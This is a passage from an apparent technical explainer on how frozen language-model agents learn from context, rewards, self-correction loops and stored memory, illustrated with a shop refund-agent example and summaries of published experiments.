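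The formula requires a to be non-zero. Of the many matrices that would have the same effect, this ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries. Real transformers also carry each layer's input past the layer and add it back afterwards, so an exact match also requires changing a second set of parameters, the biases. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, a follow-up by Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), extends the proof to the design of Google's Gemma models, provided certain intermediate values are all non-zero.

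The computer never calculates ΔW, and the weights in its memory don't change. The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights and for a context full of nonsense, so it isn't evidence that a context has taught the model anything. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient descent steps, but they acknowledge that this works for any series of additive changes.

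Their comparison with fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, is better evidence of learning. They gave a trained transformer regression examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned its weights on the same examples. The error fell in similar ways, and the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the real ones. But this experiment also used linear regression, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

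Despite this result, the refund agent can still be called a frozen novice, because ΔW depends on a, and therefore on the query. The change that helps with the mug is a different matrix from the one that helps with the teapot, and neither lasts.

### What trained language models do

Von Oswald and colleagues use networks trained only on regression problems to support the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on the examples in the context. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that this is weak evidence that ordinary language models, which are trained to predict text, do the same.

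Some of their objections concern the construction. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights, it would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also builds the number of examples into a fixed matrix, as the N in η/N, although a language model can handle varying numbers of examples. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to learn from examples held steady while the weights kept changing during part of training, so it can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

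Changing the order of the examples provides a more direct test. Gradient descent on a batch ignores order because it sums the examples' gradients. Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples into LLaMA-7B's context in ten different orders, and its output probabilities shifted substantially. The shifts were smaller when they fine-tuned the model on the examples in different orders, even with methods that process examples one at a time.

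Shen and colleagues also compared the model's ten most probable next tokens after prompting with its ten most probable after fine-tuning on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on so few examples also worked badly. On the news task it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that a prompted language model behaves as if gradient descent had updated its weights, but it doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis. Shen and colleagues could not test every subset of the weights. Sensitivity to order is evidence only against procedures that ignore order, and a model might give later examples more influence while still running some kind of learning procedure. The results also don't contradict Dherin and colleagues' equivalence, because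 their ΔW can depend on the order of the context.

Examples might also help a model recognise a task it already knows. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones did little harm to performance, which suggests that the examples mostly show the model what kind of task it has. Dherin and colleagues describe later work that complicates this finding, in which larger models do start to follow deliberately switched labels. Recognition might be enough for the refund agent, because a model that was trained on many examples of pro-rata refunds may only need a sign that this shop uses them.

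Even granting the objections, transformers can run a learning procedure in their activations, and some do so after training on simple problems. Nobody has shown that in-context learning in a large language model works by gradient descent, so experiments are needed to establish how such models behave.

### Learning from rewards alone

The supervisor tells the refund agent the right amount, but many environments return only a score, so the agent has to find out for itself what would score better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a frozen model might do this through in-context reinforcement learning, in which the harness records each situation, action and reward, adds them to the context and calls the model again. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), which argues for this method, uses one prompt to request a response completely different from every earlier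 attempt and another to request a response that will earn a higher reward.

If this is reinforcement learning, false rewards should ruin it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text-based game set in a simulated science class. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, up to ten of its earlier attempts at a task, each with its reward. The runs lasted 50 episodes on programming, where the reward was the share of tests passed, and 10 on ScienceWorld.

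With true rewards, the model clearly outscored the same model without any history. It did about as well with random rewards or no rewards. In the harshest condition, the researchers flipped the rewards, so that a program passing 90% of its tests was given a score of 0.1. The model still did much better than without history and, on programming, only slightly worse than with true rewards. Very little of what the model gained from its past attempts therefore came from the scores.

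A second experiment gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same five attempts under every reward condition. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 did no better than without history, 133 improved whether or not the rewards were true, and only 14 did best with true rewards. Ties did not count as doing best with true rewards, so 14 may be an underestimate, but no model did best with true rewards on more than two of the 30 problems in either benchmark.

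Imitation seems to explain much of this. Without history, 16.3% of Qwen's programs matched one of ten stored attempts by coincidence. When Kwon and colleagues put those attempts in the context, without rewards, the share rose to 34.3%. The model also copied bad attempts. It reproduced the worst of the ten in 2.5% of its answers when the context contained that attempt with its true low score, compared with 0.7% without history. Marking all the attempts as failures, or telling the model not to repeat them, barely reduced the copying. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong lowered the share of matching programs to about 12%.

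The rewards had an effect in the right direction, but Kwon and colleagues put it at no more than about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. They conclude that the models were doing ordinary in-context learning with a score attached. They did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion weights, or any trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. If larger models behave the same way, a log full of rejected $40 proposals could make the refund agent more likely to propose $40 again.

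Some of their further claims are less secure. They report that scrambled attempts help as much as intact ones, provided they come from the right task. The programming results support this well. The average reward was 0.243 for attempts with reordered lines, 0.245 for intact ones and 0.122 for attempts at a different problem. But on ScienceWorld, attempts from a different task scored −43.0 and the model's own history scored −42.2, so the choice of task hardly mattered there.

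### Failures to explore

An agent that learns from rewards also has to try actions whose rewards it doesn't know. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tests this with a very easy exploration problem, a bandit with three arms. In the simplest version, the arms always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once reveals the best. The experiments varied only the arms' names, which were either random strings or "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The descriptive names either matched the rewards or had the top and bottom names swapped.

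Their measure is normalised regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm, divided by the loss from always choosing the worst. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. These are the results when the prompt openly described the task as a bandit problem:

| Player | Random names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
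| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB1. With swapped names, Qwen and OLMo mostly stayed with the arm called "Highest", which gave a reward of 25, and never learned that another arm gave three times as much. On the clothing recommendation task, OLMo's regret with swapped names was 1.00 because it chose the worst item every time. Gemini did much better when the swapped names were ranks, but its regret rose to 0.56 on the clothing task, where the names were misleading about which clothes would suit the user.

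The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the gaps between arms were the same. A reward of 25 looks like success when there is nothing to compare it with, whereas a loss suggests that something is wrong. Warning the models about misleading names usually reduced regret when the names were swapped and usually increased it when the names were accurate. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but the gap between 0.00 and 0.79 is too large to be noise.

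*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found similar trouble on three larger tasks, where the models it describes as state of the art often did significantly worse than simple hand-written strategies. Giving the models more steps helped only a little. Splitting the same number of steps among several independent runs helped more, although the researchers had proved that it should bring no gain on these tasks. This may be because a run that settles too early on a poor option wastes only its own share of the steps.

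Longer reasoning seems to help models use evidence more than it helps them collect it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Some buttons are occasionally blocked. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time and perfect play 67.8%. The 46 people who completed the study averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

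Guiomar and colleagues then worked out how much of each player's shortfall came from pressing uninformative buttons and how much from drawing the wrong conclusion. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people did. Every model chose buttons less well than people did, even though at least one spent more tokens on each button choice than on its final answer.

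None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and Gemini's results in the bandit game suggest that some exploration failures shrink as models improve. In agents used now, these failures are hard to notice because the log contains no results for options the agent never tried. If the refund agent always proposes the first amount that seems acceptable, its context will contain no evidence that another amount would have been better.

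### Where the effect of context ends

The effect of a context ends with the context. Dherin and colleagues tried to make it more permanent by fitting a single change, which they call a "thought patch", to the different ΔW matrices for up to 100 queries. With enough queries, the patch also worked well on new ones, but the model was a one-layer transformer doing linear regression. Adding such a patch to a deployed model would be a weight update.

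The context window is also finite. Shen and colleagues could fine-tune LLaMA-7B on 512 examples but could not fit the same examples in its context. Current windows are much longer, but a long-running agent's log can still outgrow them. Long contexts also require a lot of computation, because attention compares each new token with the ones before it. Still, keeping the raw history is a strong baseline in benchmarks of learning from experience, as long as it fits.

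A model doesn't use everything in its context equally, even when it all fits. In Kwon and colleagues' copying experiment, Qwen reproduced the best of the ten stored attempts in 3.0% of its answers. Moving that attempt to the beginning raised the figure to 5.5%, and moving it to the end raised it to 13.2%, although its text and reward stayed the same. Moving the worst attempt made almost no difference. The context held only ten short programs, so this result doesn't show how position matters across hundreds of pages.

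Removing text can therefore help. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that periodically replacing the interaction history with a summary that preserved the key discoveries improved their models' exploration.

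## Correcting mistakes during a task

An agent can often correct its work before anyone relies on it. Researchers call this self-correction, but the term covers two very different procedures. In one, the model checks its own answer for mistakes using only the text already in its context. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named this intrinsic self-correction. In the other, something outside the model supplies new information, such as a failed test, a compiler's error message, a search result or the outcome of an action in a simulator.

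Rereading can help, since the context may already contain the facts that expose a mistake, such as the $90 paid for the three cushions. But the model may misjudge its answer for the same reason that it got the answer wrong. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses information theory to argue that if one hidden weakness shapes all of a model's judgements of its answer, repeated self-critique can raise confidence without adding independent evidence.

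### A repair loop step by step

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent for a function that works out refunds on items from a set.

1. The agent makes a first attempt, which divides the price paid by the number of items.
2. The harness runs the shop's tests. A cushion from the $90 set should give $30, and does. A cup from the $60 teapot set should give $7.50, but the function returns $12. The harness adds "expected 7.50, got 12.00" to the context.
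3. The model looks for a cause. It now has a fact that it lacked before, and finds that equal division ignores the items' list prices.
4. The agent revises the function to split the price in proportion to list prices, which gives the correct $7.50.
5. The harness runs every test again, including the cushion, because a repair can break something that worked. Both tests pass and the loop stops.

If a test still failed, the harness would add the new result to the context and repeat the loop, up to some limit. *HAFixAgent* (2025) describes a program-repair agent that stops when it succeeds or reaches a limit on steps, cost or time. *ExecCritic* (2026) allows at most five revisions after the first, resets the workspace before each test run, and submits the code as soon as it passes.

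Another agent can also do the checking. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a testing agent opens a web application in a browser, edits a title, saves it and reloads the page, but the old title is still there. The coding agent is told about the mismatch, receives the recorded actions and screenshots, and revises the code. The testing agent then tries again with the same expected result.

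A system can also repair code without testing it repeatedly. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) points to Agentless, which locates a fault and then repairs it without repeatedly running the program, yet still gets competitive results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

### A model with two states

Whether a round of revision helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the round, b the probability that the round breaks a right answer, and c the probability that it fixes a wrong one. Accuracy after the round is

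a_new = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

If b and c stay the same, accuracy stops changing when the answers broken balance the answers fixed, which happens at c/(b + c). Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − b − c. Here are two cases that both start at 60%:

| b | c | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

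In the top row, a round is as likely to correct a wrong answer as it is to make a right answer wrong. Accuracy still falls because there are more right answers than wrong ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same model in different notation. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round of unaided revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Across eight models and eight datasets, the predicted curves were close to those measured over five rounds. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small open model, to values from 0% to 100%. Accuracy always converged to the same level, so revision made a set of entirely correct answers worse. If a perfect checker stops the model from changing correct answers, b is zero and the limit is 100%.

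The good fit is partly due to the design. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer in each round, so it could not react to a history of failures as a coding agent does. Questions also differ in difficulty, and the easiest mistakes may be corrected first. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and few more afterwards. Had it kept fixing 20% of the remaining errors each round, it would have fixed 49% after three. GPT-3.5 reached 68% by the third round. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often lay in how it set up the problem.

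The model also gives a rule for when to revise at all. A round raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ab, or equivalently if

c/b > a/(1 − a)

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng recommend another round of correction only when it would fix more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. This requirement gets much stricter as initial accuracy rises, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the percentage of wrong answers fixed must be more than 3 times the percentage of right answers broken when initial accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. At 95%, a procedure that breaks more than about 5% of right answers will lower accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

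A model's chances of keeping a right answer and of fixing a wrong one vary with its context and instructions. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the context also contained material on the task from another model, it broke 100. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that prompts that made models better at keeping right answers also made them worse at fixing wrong ones, and vice versa.

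### The early experiments

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave an agent several attempts at the same task. After each failure, a language model wrote a short diagnosis, and the harness put up to three of these into the context for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retrying. An otherwise similar agent without the diagnoses stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The agent started again on a crude signal, when it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions.

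Reflexion also raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from 80% to 91%, using tests that the model wrote for itself. To see which parts mattered, Shinn and colleagues removed them one at a time on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with the full method, 60% with tests but no written diagnoses, and 52% with diagnoses but no tests. The differences from the unaided score are only four problems each, so the experiment is suggestive at best. But the fall to 52% fits the two-state model, because without tests the agent couldn't tell when to stop and damaged programs that already worked.

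Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, put the outside tool at the centre of the method. The model answers a question, searches the web for evidence, writes a critique based on what it finds and revises the answer. It does this up to three times, stopping early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row. These are ChatGPT's scores on two sets of factual questions, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer:

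| Method | AmbigNQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 64.3 | 42.8 |
| CRITIC without search | 67.3 | 46.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 74.9 | 52.9 |
| Search from the start | 64.8 | 50.2 |
| Search from the start, then CRITIC | 72.2 | 50.0 |

Search accounts for most of the gain in the third row. On HotpotQA, a model that could search from the start did nearly as well, and correcting its answers afterwards did not improve them. On school maths problems, correction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% with a program interpreter and to 77.0% without one. An interpreter can show that a program runs and what it outputs, but not that the program represents the problem correctly.

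Huang and colleagues tested revision with no outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. In a separate condition, they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right.

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | Stopping with correct answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
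| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column explains some of the earlier optimism, because several studies, including Reflexion on HotpotQA, had used correct answers in this way. An agent in use doesn't have the correct answers, because people use it for questions they can't already answer.

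When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 maths problems without the answer key, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round. Reitich points out that, because only nine answers were wrong to begin with, between 8 and 17 right answers must have become wrong, a range Huang and colleagues did not report. With the answer key, which prevented GPT-4 from changing right answers, it fixed four of the nine wrong answers.

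Huang and colleagues also questioned the baselines. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, producing nine responses to each, they reached 83.0% accuracy, but a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%. An earlier study had reported large gains from self-correction on a sentence-writing task, mainly because the correction round supplied instructions that should have been in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

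*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned these complaints into rules for reading the literature. A fair test starts from the best first answer the model can produce, and if the correction step has a search engine, the first attempt should have it too. The review, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself helps on general tasks, with an exception for tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. Self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, or after fine-tuning on large amounts of data.

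### Models trained to reason and revise

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had little training in revising their own work. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length and often correct themselves before giving a first answer. Training a model on examples of corrections is less effective. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes two failures that Kumar and colleagues identified in 2024: a model may learn to fix the errors in its training examples but not its own, or it may learn to give a strong first answer and then barely revise it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) covered a wide range of plausible errors to address the first failure, but that wasn't enough.

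*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses solutions that start correctly and then contain a wrong step, and trains the model to prefer a continuation that repairs the step over one that builds on it. Training does not always produce self-correction, however. The 2026 study that recounts Kumar's findings also applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, and they did not learn to correct themselves in Korean.

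*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of unaided revision, covering 29 open-weight models, some trained for reasoning. Each model reconsidered its answers once, and accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on telling causes from correlations. The results of 2023 therefore no longer hold for every model and task, but asking a model to check its answer can still lower its accuracy.

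Three of Zhang's models show how differently a second pass can turn out on the same 1,319 maths problems:

| Model | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 230 | 381 | 44 | 567 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,049 | 130 | 44 | 1,135 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,220 | 27 | 31 | 1,216 |

Llama's gain is the largest but the least impressive. It changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its starting score of 17% on school maths is so low that the second pass may have made up for a poor first prompt. The DeepSeek model, which is trained for reasoning, is better evidence that unaided revision can work. It fixed 48% of its errors and got 4% of its right answers wrong on revision. Phi-4 fixed 27% of its errors and spoiled only 2.5% of its right answers, but its score still fell because it started with about 12 right answers for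 every wrong one. The limit on reasoning length also cut off about half of Phi-4's first attempts, so its result may not hold with a higher limit.

A more structured check can work better than a general request to reconsider. *BiVerify* (2026) has a model check mathematical answers in two directions, and accuracy on 1,190 problems rose from 45.6% to 65.7%. The procedure corrected about 40% of the wrong answers (261) and made about 4% of the right ones wrong (22). The first two checks produced 85% of the improvement. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) likewise found that most of the gain in two Qwen3 reasoning models came from the first correction round, and that the larger model did slightly worse in the third.

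Precise outside feedback helps the strongest models a great deal. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text under rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the average across all models was 55.5%, and the weakest scored 17.4%.

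The gaps came partly from how the models revised their drafts. Starting from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B finished between 42.5 and 77.1 percentage points ahead of three other small models. Some models hardly acted on the feedback. For requests ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20, the median change in one Qwen3 model's word count was zero.

Although these tasks are artificial and the feedback is almost an instruction, they show that the best current models can reliably use a correct and complete report of what is wrong. Studies of unaided revision have mostly used smaller open models, so they don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would replace their own right answers with wrong ones.

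### When the checker is weak

If the shop's tests had covered only cushions and mugs, for which equal division gives the right refund, the first version of the function would have passed. The loop would have ended there, even though that version refunds $12 for a $10 cup.

The two-state model doesn't account for this problem because in it every wrong answer can still be corrected. For example, an agent might write 100 programs, of which 60 are right. The tests pass those 60, but also 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Each time the agent revises a failing program, the new version has a 40% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 50% chance of failing again. If the agent keeps revising until everything passes, 24 of the 30 failing programs end up right and 6 end up wrong. All 100 programs then pass, but only 84 are right. With b = 0, the two-state model would have predicted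 100 right.

Reflexion had this problem on MBPP, another set of Python problems, where it lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Because these programs passed, the loop stopped without correcting them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models the general case of a checker that can't detect a fixed set of errors. Correcting other errors may indirectly remove some of the hidden ones, but in the paper's simulation about 25% of answers stayed wrong in the long run.

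Tests can also fail correct programs. Of the programs that failed GPT-4's tests, 59% were correct on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues considered this the less harmful kind of error, since the model may notice that the test is wrong and leave the code alone. But the model may also break correct code while trying to fix it. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two existing correction methods wrongly flagged correct programs on many problems, and one of them left accuracy below that of the uncorrected code. *ExecCritic* lets its agent submit a program that fails the generated test if the test looks incomplete, too specific or wrong. To use this option well, the agent needs the kind of unaided judgement that the test was meant to replace.

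Some harnesses have no test for the answer to pass, so they stop when it stops changing, as CRITIC did. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly refine paper abstracts and found that the text soon settled. The paper suggests using the size of the edits as a stopping rule. This saves computation, but an answer can stop changing while it is still wrong if the model can't find a way to improve it.

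Repetition is a problem even when the checker is perfect. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and after a repeat the model was much less likely to succeed. One reason may be the copying that Kwon and colleagues observed, since each failed draft stays in the context as an example to imitate. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier exchanges while keeping the current draft and its feedback. This changed how often models escaped the repetition but did not reliably improve their final success.

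## Memory that carries lessons to later tasks

By the time the coding agent's refund function passes its tests, the log contains a lesson for later tasks: dividing a set's price equally among its items gives wrong refunds when the items have different list prices. Getting from a mistake to a better decision on a later task takes eight steps: record, judge, distil, store, retrieve, place in context, act and revise.

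### One lesson through eight steps

On Monday the harness **records** the customer's message, the order, the $40 proposal, the rejection and the corrected $30. It can't record a reason the supervisor never typed. Some systems keep only part of the log. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that researches questions on the web and saves only the last step of each run to keep its memory compact. A discovery from the middle of a run is lost unless the last step mentions it.

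Something must then **judge** whether the run succeeded. The supervisor does this in the shop, and Memento gives each run a reward of 1 or 0. If an agent judges its own work and mistakes a failure for a success, it saves the failure as an example to follow.

To **distil** the episode is to reduce it to something shorter and more general, such as "refund the item's share of the price paid". This is a good rule, but it doesn't explain how to work out the share, because the episode involved three identical cushions and the question never came up.

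When several agents **store** rules in a shared memory, they can damage it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can use one store at once without overwriting each other. But 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's memory research, describes a company test in which several agents filled in a shared table of contract terms, overwrote one another's entries and missed some terms. The legal briefing that Claude wrote from these notes covered 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage improved once each contract had its own page with a single author.

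On Tuesday the harness has to **retrieve** the rule. Many systems search for stored text that resembles the new request, and a message about a mug may match an old case of a chipped mug better than text about three cushions. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a harness tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles recur. The harness had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose six memory entries before seeing each task, and the right rule appeared on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Other harnesses leave the search to the model, which may not search. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten.

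The harness must also place the rule in context. As Letta puts it, what an agent remembers "is fundamentally determined by what exists in its context window". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, so a rule further down has no effect unless the agent looks it up. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model follows long instruction files less faithfully, so loading everything isn't a good alternative.

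Once the rule is in its context, the model still has to **act** on it. It must recognise two mugs for $18 as a set, find the price paid and ignore the $12 on the price list. Finally, someone or something has to **revise** the rule when a new case exposes a gap, as the teapot set does. Researchers have paid less attention to this last step. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) quotes a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

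Small losses compound over eight steps. If each step preserved a lesson 90% of the time, independently of the others, the lesson would survive all eight only 43% of the time. With retrieval at 26%, as in the Continual-ARC example, and the other seven steps still at 90%, the figure would be 12%.

### How stored cases change a frozen model's choices

Memento describes retrieving and acting with the same kind of formula as *Memento-Skills*. Its memory M is a list of cases, each consisting of a situation, an action and a reward, and the retrieval policy μ picks one of these cases, c, for the frozen model p:

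π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here s is the current situation, and M is the persistent state that earlier formulas called s. After acting, the agent adds the new case to M, so the sum has more terms the next time.

Suppose the situation is Tuesday's mug, for which the right refund is $9. Before Monday, M holds a single case, a chipped plate for which the agent refunded the full list price. Monday adds two more, the rejected $40 and the approved $30. With invented figures:

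| Case in context | p($9 given this case) | μ before Monday | μ after Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, full refund, approved | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cushion, $40, rejected | 0.4 | not in M | 0.4 |
| Cushion, $30, approved | 0.9 | not in M | 0.4 |

Before Monday, the agent proposes $9 with probability 0.2. Afterwards, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56. The second column stays the same because the model is frozen. Only the available cases changed on Monday. The rejected case helps less than the approved one because the model may copy the $40 even though it is labelled as rejected, as Kwon and colleagues found with low-scoring programs.

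Unlike the equation, which samples one case, the real system puts several cases into the context together. Its simpler version converts each situation to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the stored cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new situation.

### When the retrieval policy is itself trained

The simple version treats both cushion cases alike, since both concern the same order. A more ambitious version of Memento learns which cases actually help. It estimates Q(s, c), the reward to expect if the agent sees case c in situation s. When rewards are only 1 or 0 and each decision stands alone, Q is the probability of success. The best retrieval policy, if one also wants some variety in the cases, is then

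μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′)/α)

where the sum runs over all cases c′ in M, and α sets how much variety to allow. In the mug example, the correct values of Q are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the same numbers as the model's chances of proposing $9. With α = 0.2, the formula gives the three cases probabilities of about 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90. The agent now proposes $9 about 84% of the time, up from 56%, although neither the language model nor the list of cases has changed.

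Memento estimates Q with a small two-layer neural network. After each task, the system updates this selector's weights by gradient descent to better predict whether a retrieved case leads to success. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless advertise "real-time learning without gradient updates", which is true only of the language model, since the agent system also includes the selector, which keeps training during use. A claim of "no weight updates" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which weights. An operator can delete a bad case from memory, but has to retrain or reset a selector that has learned to favour the wrong cases.

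### What Memento's cases added

Zhou and colleagues tested what the cases contributed by running the same agent with its case memory switched off. GPT-4.1 planned the steps, o4-mini carried them out, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer matched the correct one. On seven sets of factual questions that the agent had to research on the web, accuracy rose from 72.2% without cases to 80.4% with them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it rose from 17.4% to 24.4%.

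They also tested whether cases help with unfamiliar questions. The agent collected cases on four of the question sets and then used them on the other three, where its scores rose by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. This is better evidence that lessons carry over than higher scores on a second try at the same questions would be. But all seven sets consist of short factual questions, so the agent may have learned more about how to search the web well than about the subjects.

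A few cases in context produced nearly all of the improvement. The agent's average F1, the partial-credit score, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32.

Memento's learning curve is much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues ran three versions of the agent through the questions five times:

| Version | First pass | Fifth pass | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case memory | 78.65 | 84.47 | 5.82 |
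| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 | 5.01 |
| Cases chosen by the trained network | 80.46 | 85.44 | 4.98 |

The paper presents the rise as a benefit of accumulating cases. But the agent without cases, the control in the top row, improved slightly more than the other two, so something else must account for most of the rise. The best version's lead over the control shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0. Without the control, the agent would have appeared to be learning steadily from its memory.

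Memento's best-known score is 87.88% on the validation questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants that use tools. This score should be read with caution because it counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and because the agent was storing its own attempts at those same questions as it went. On GAIA's separate test questions, Memento scored 79.40% using the attempts stored from the validation set.

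### Cases, rules and programs

Systems differ most in what they write down. Monday's correction could survive as the original episode, as a rule in plain language or as a program:

| Form | What the store holds | What happens with the teapot set |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | The cushion order, the rejected $40 and the approved $30 | The model has to work out the principle and then how to apply it |
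| Rule | "Refund the item's share of the price paid" | The model has to decide what a fair share is |
| Program | A function that divides the price by the number of items | It returns $12 for a $10 cup every time until someone fixes it |

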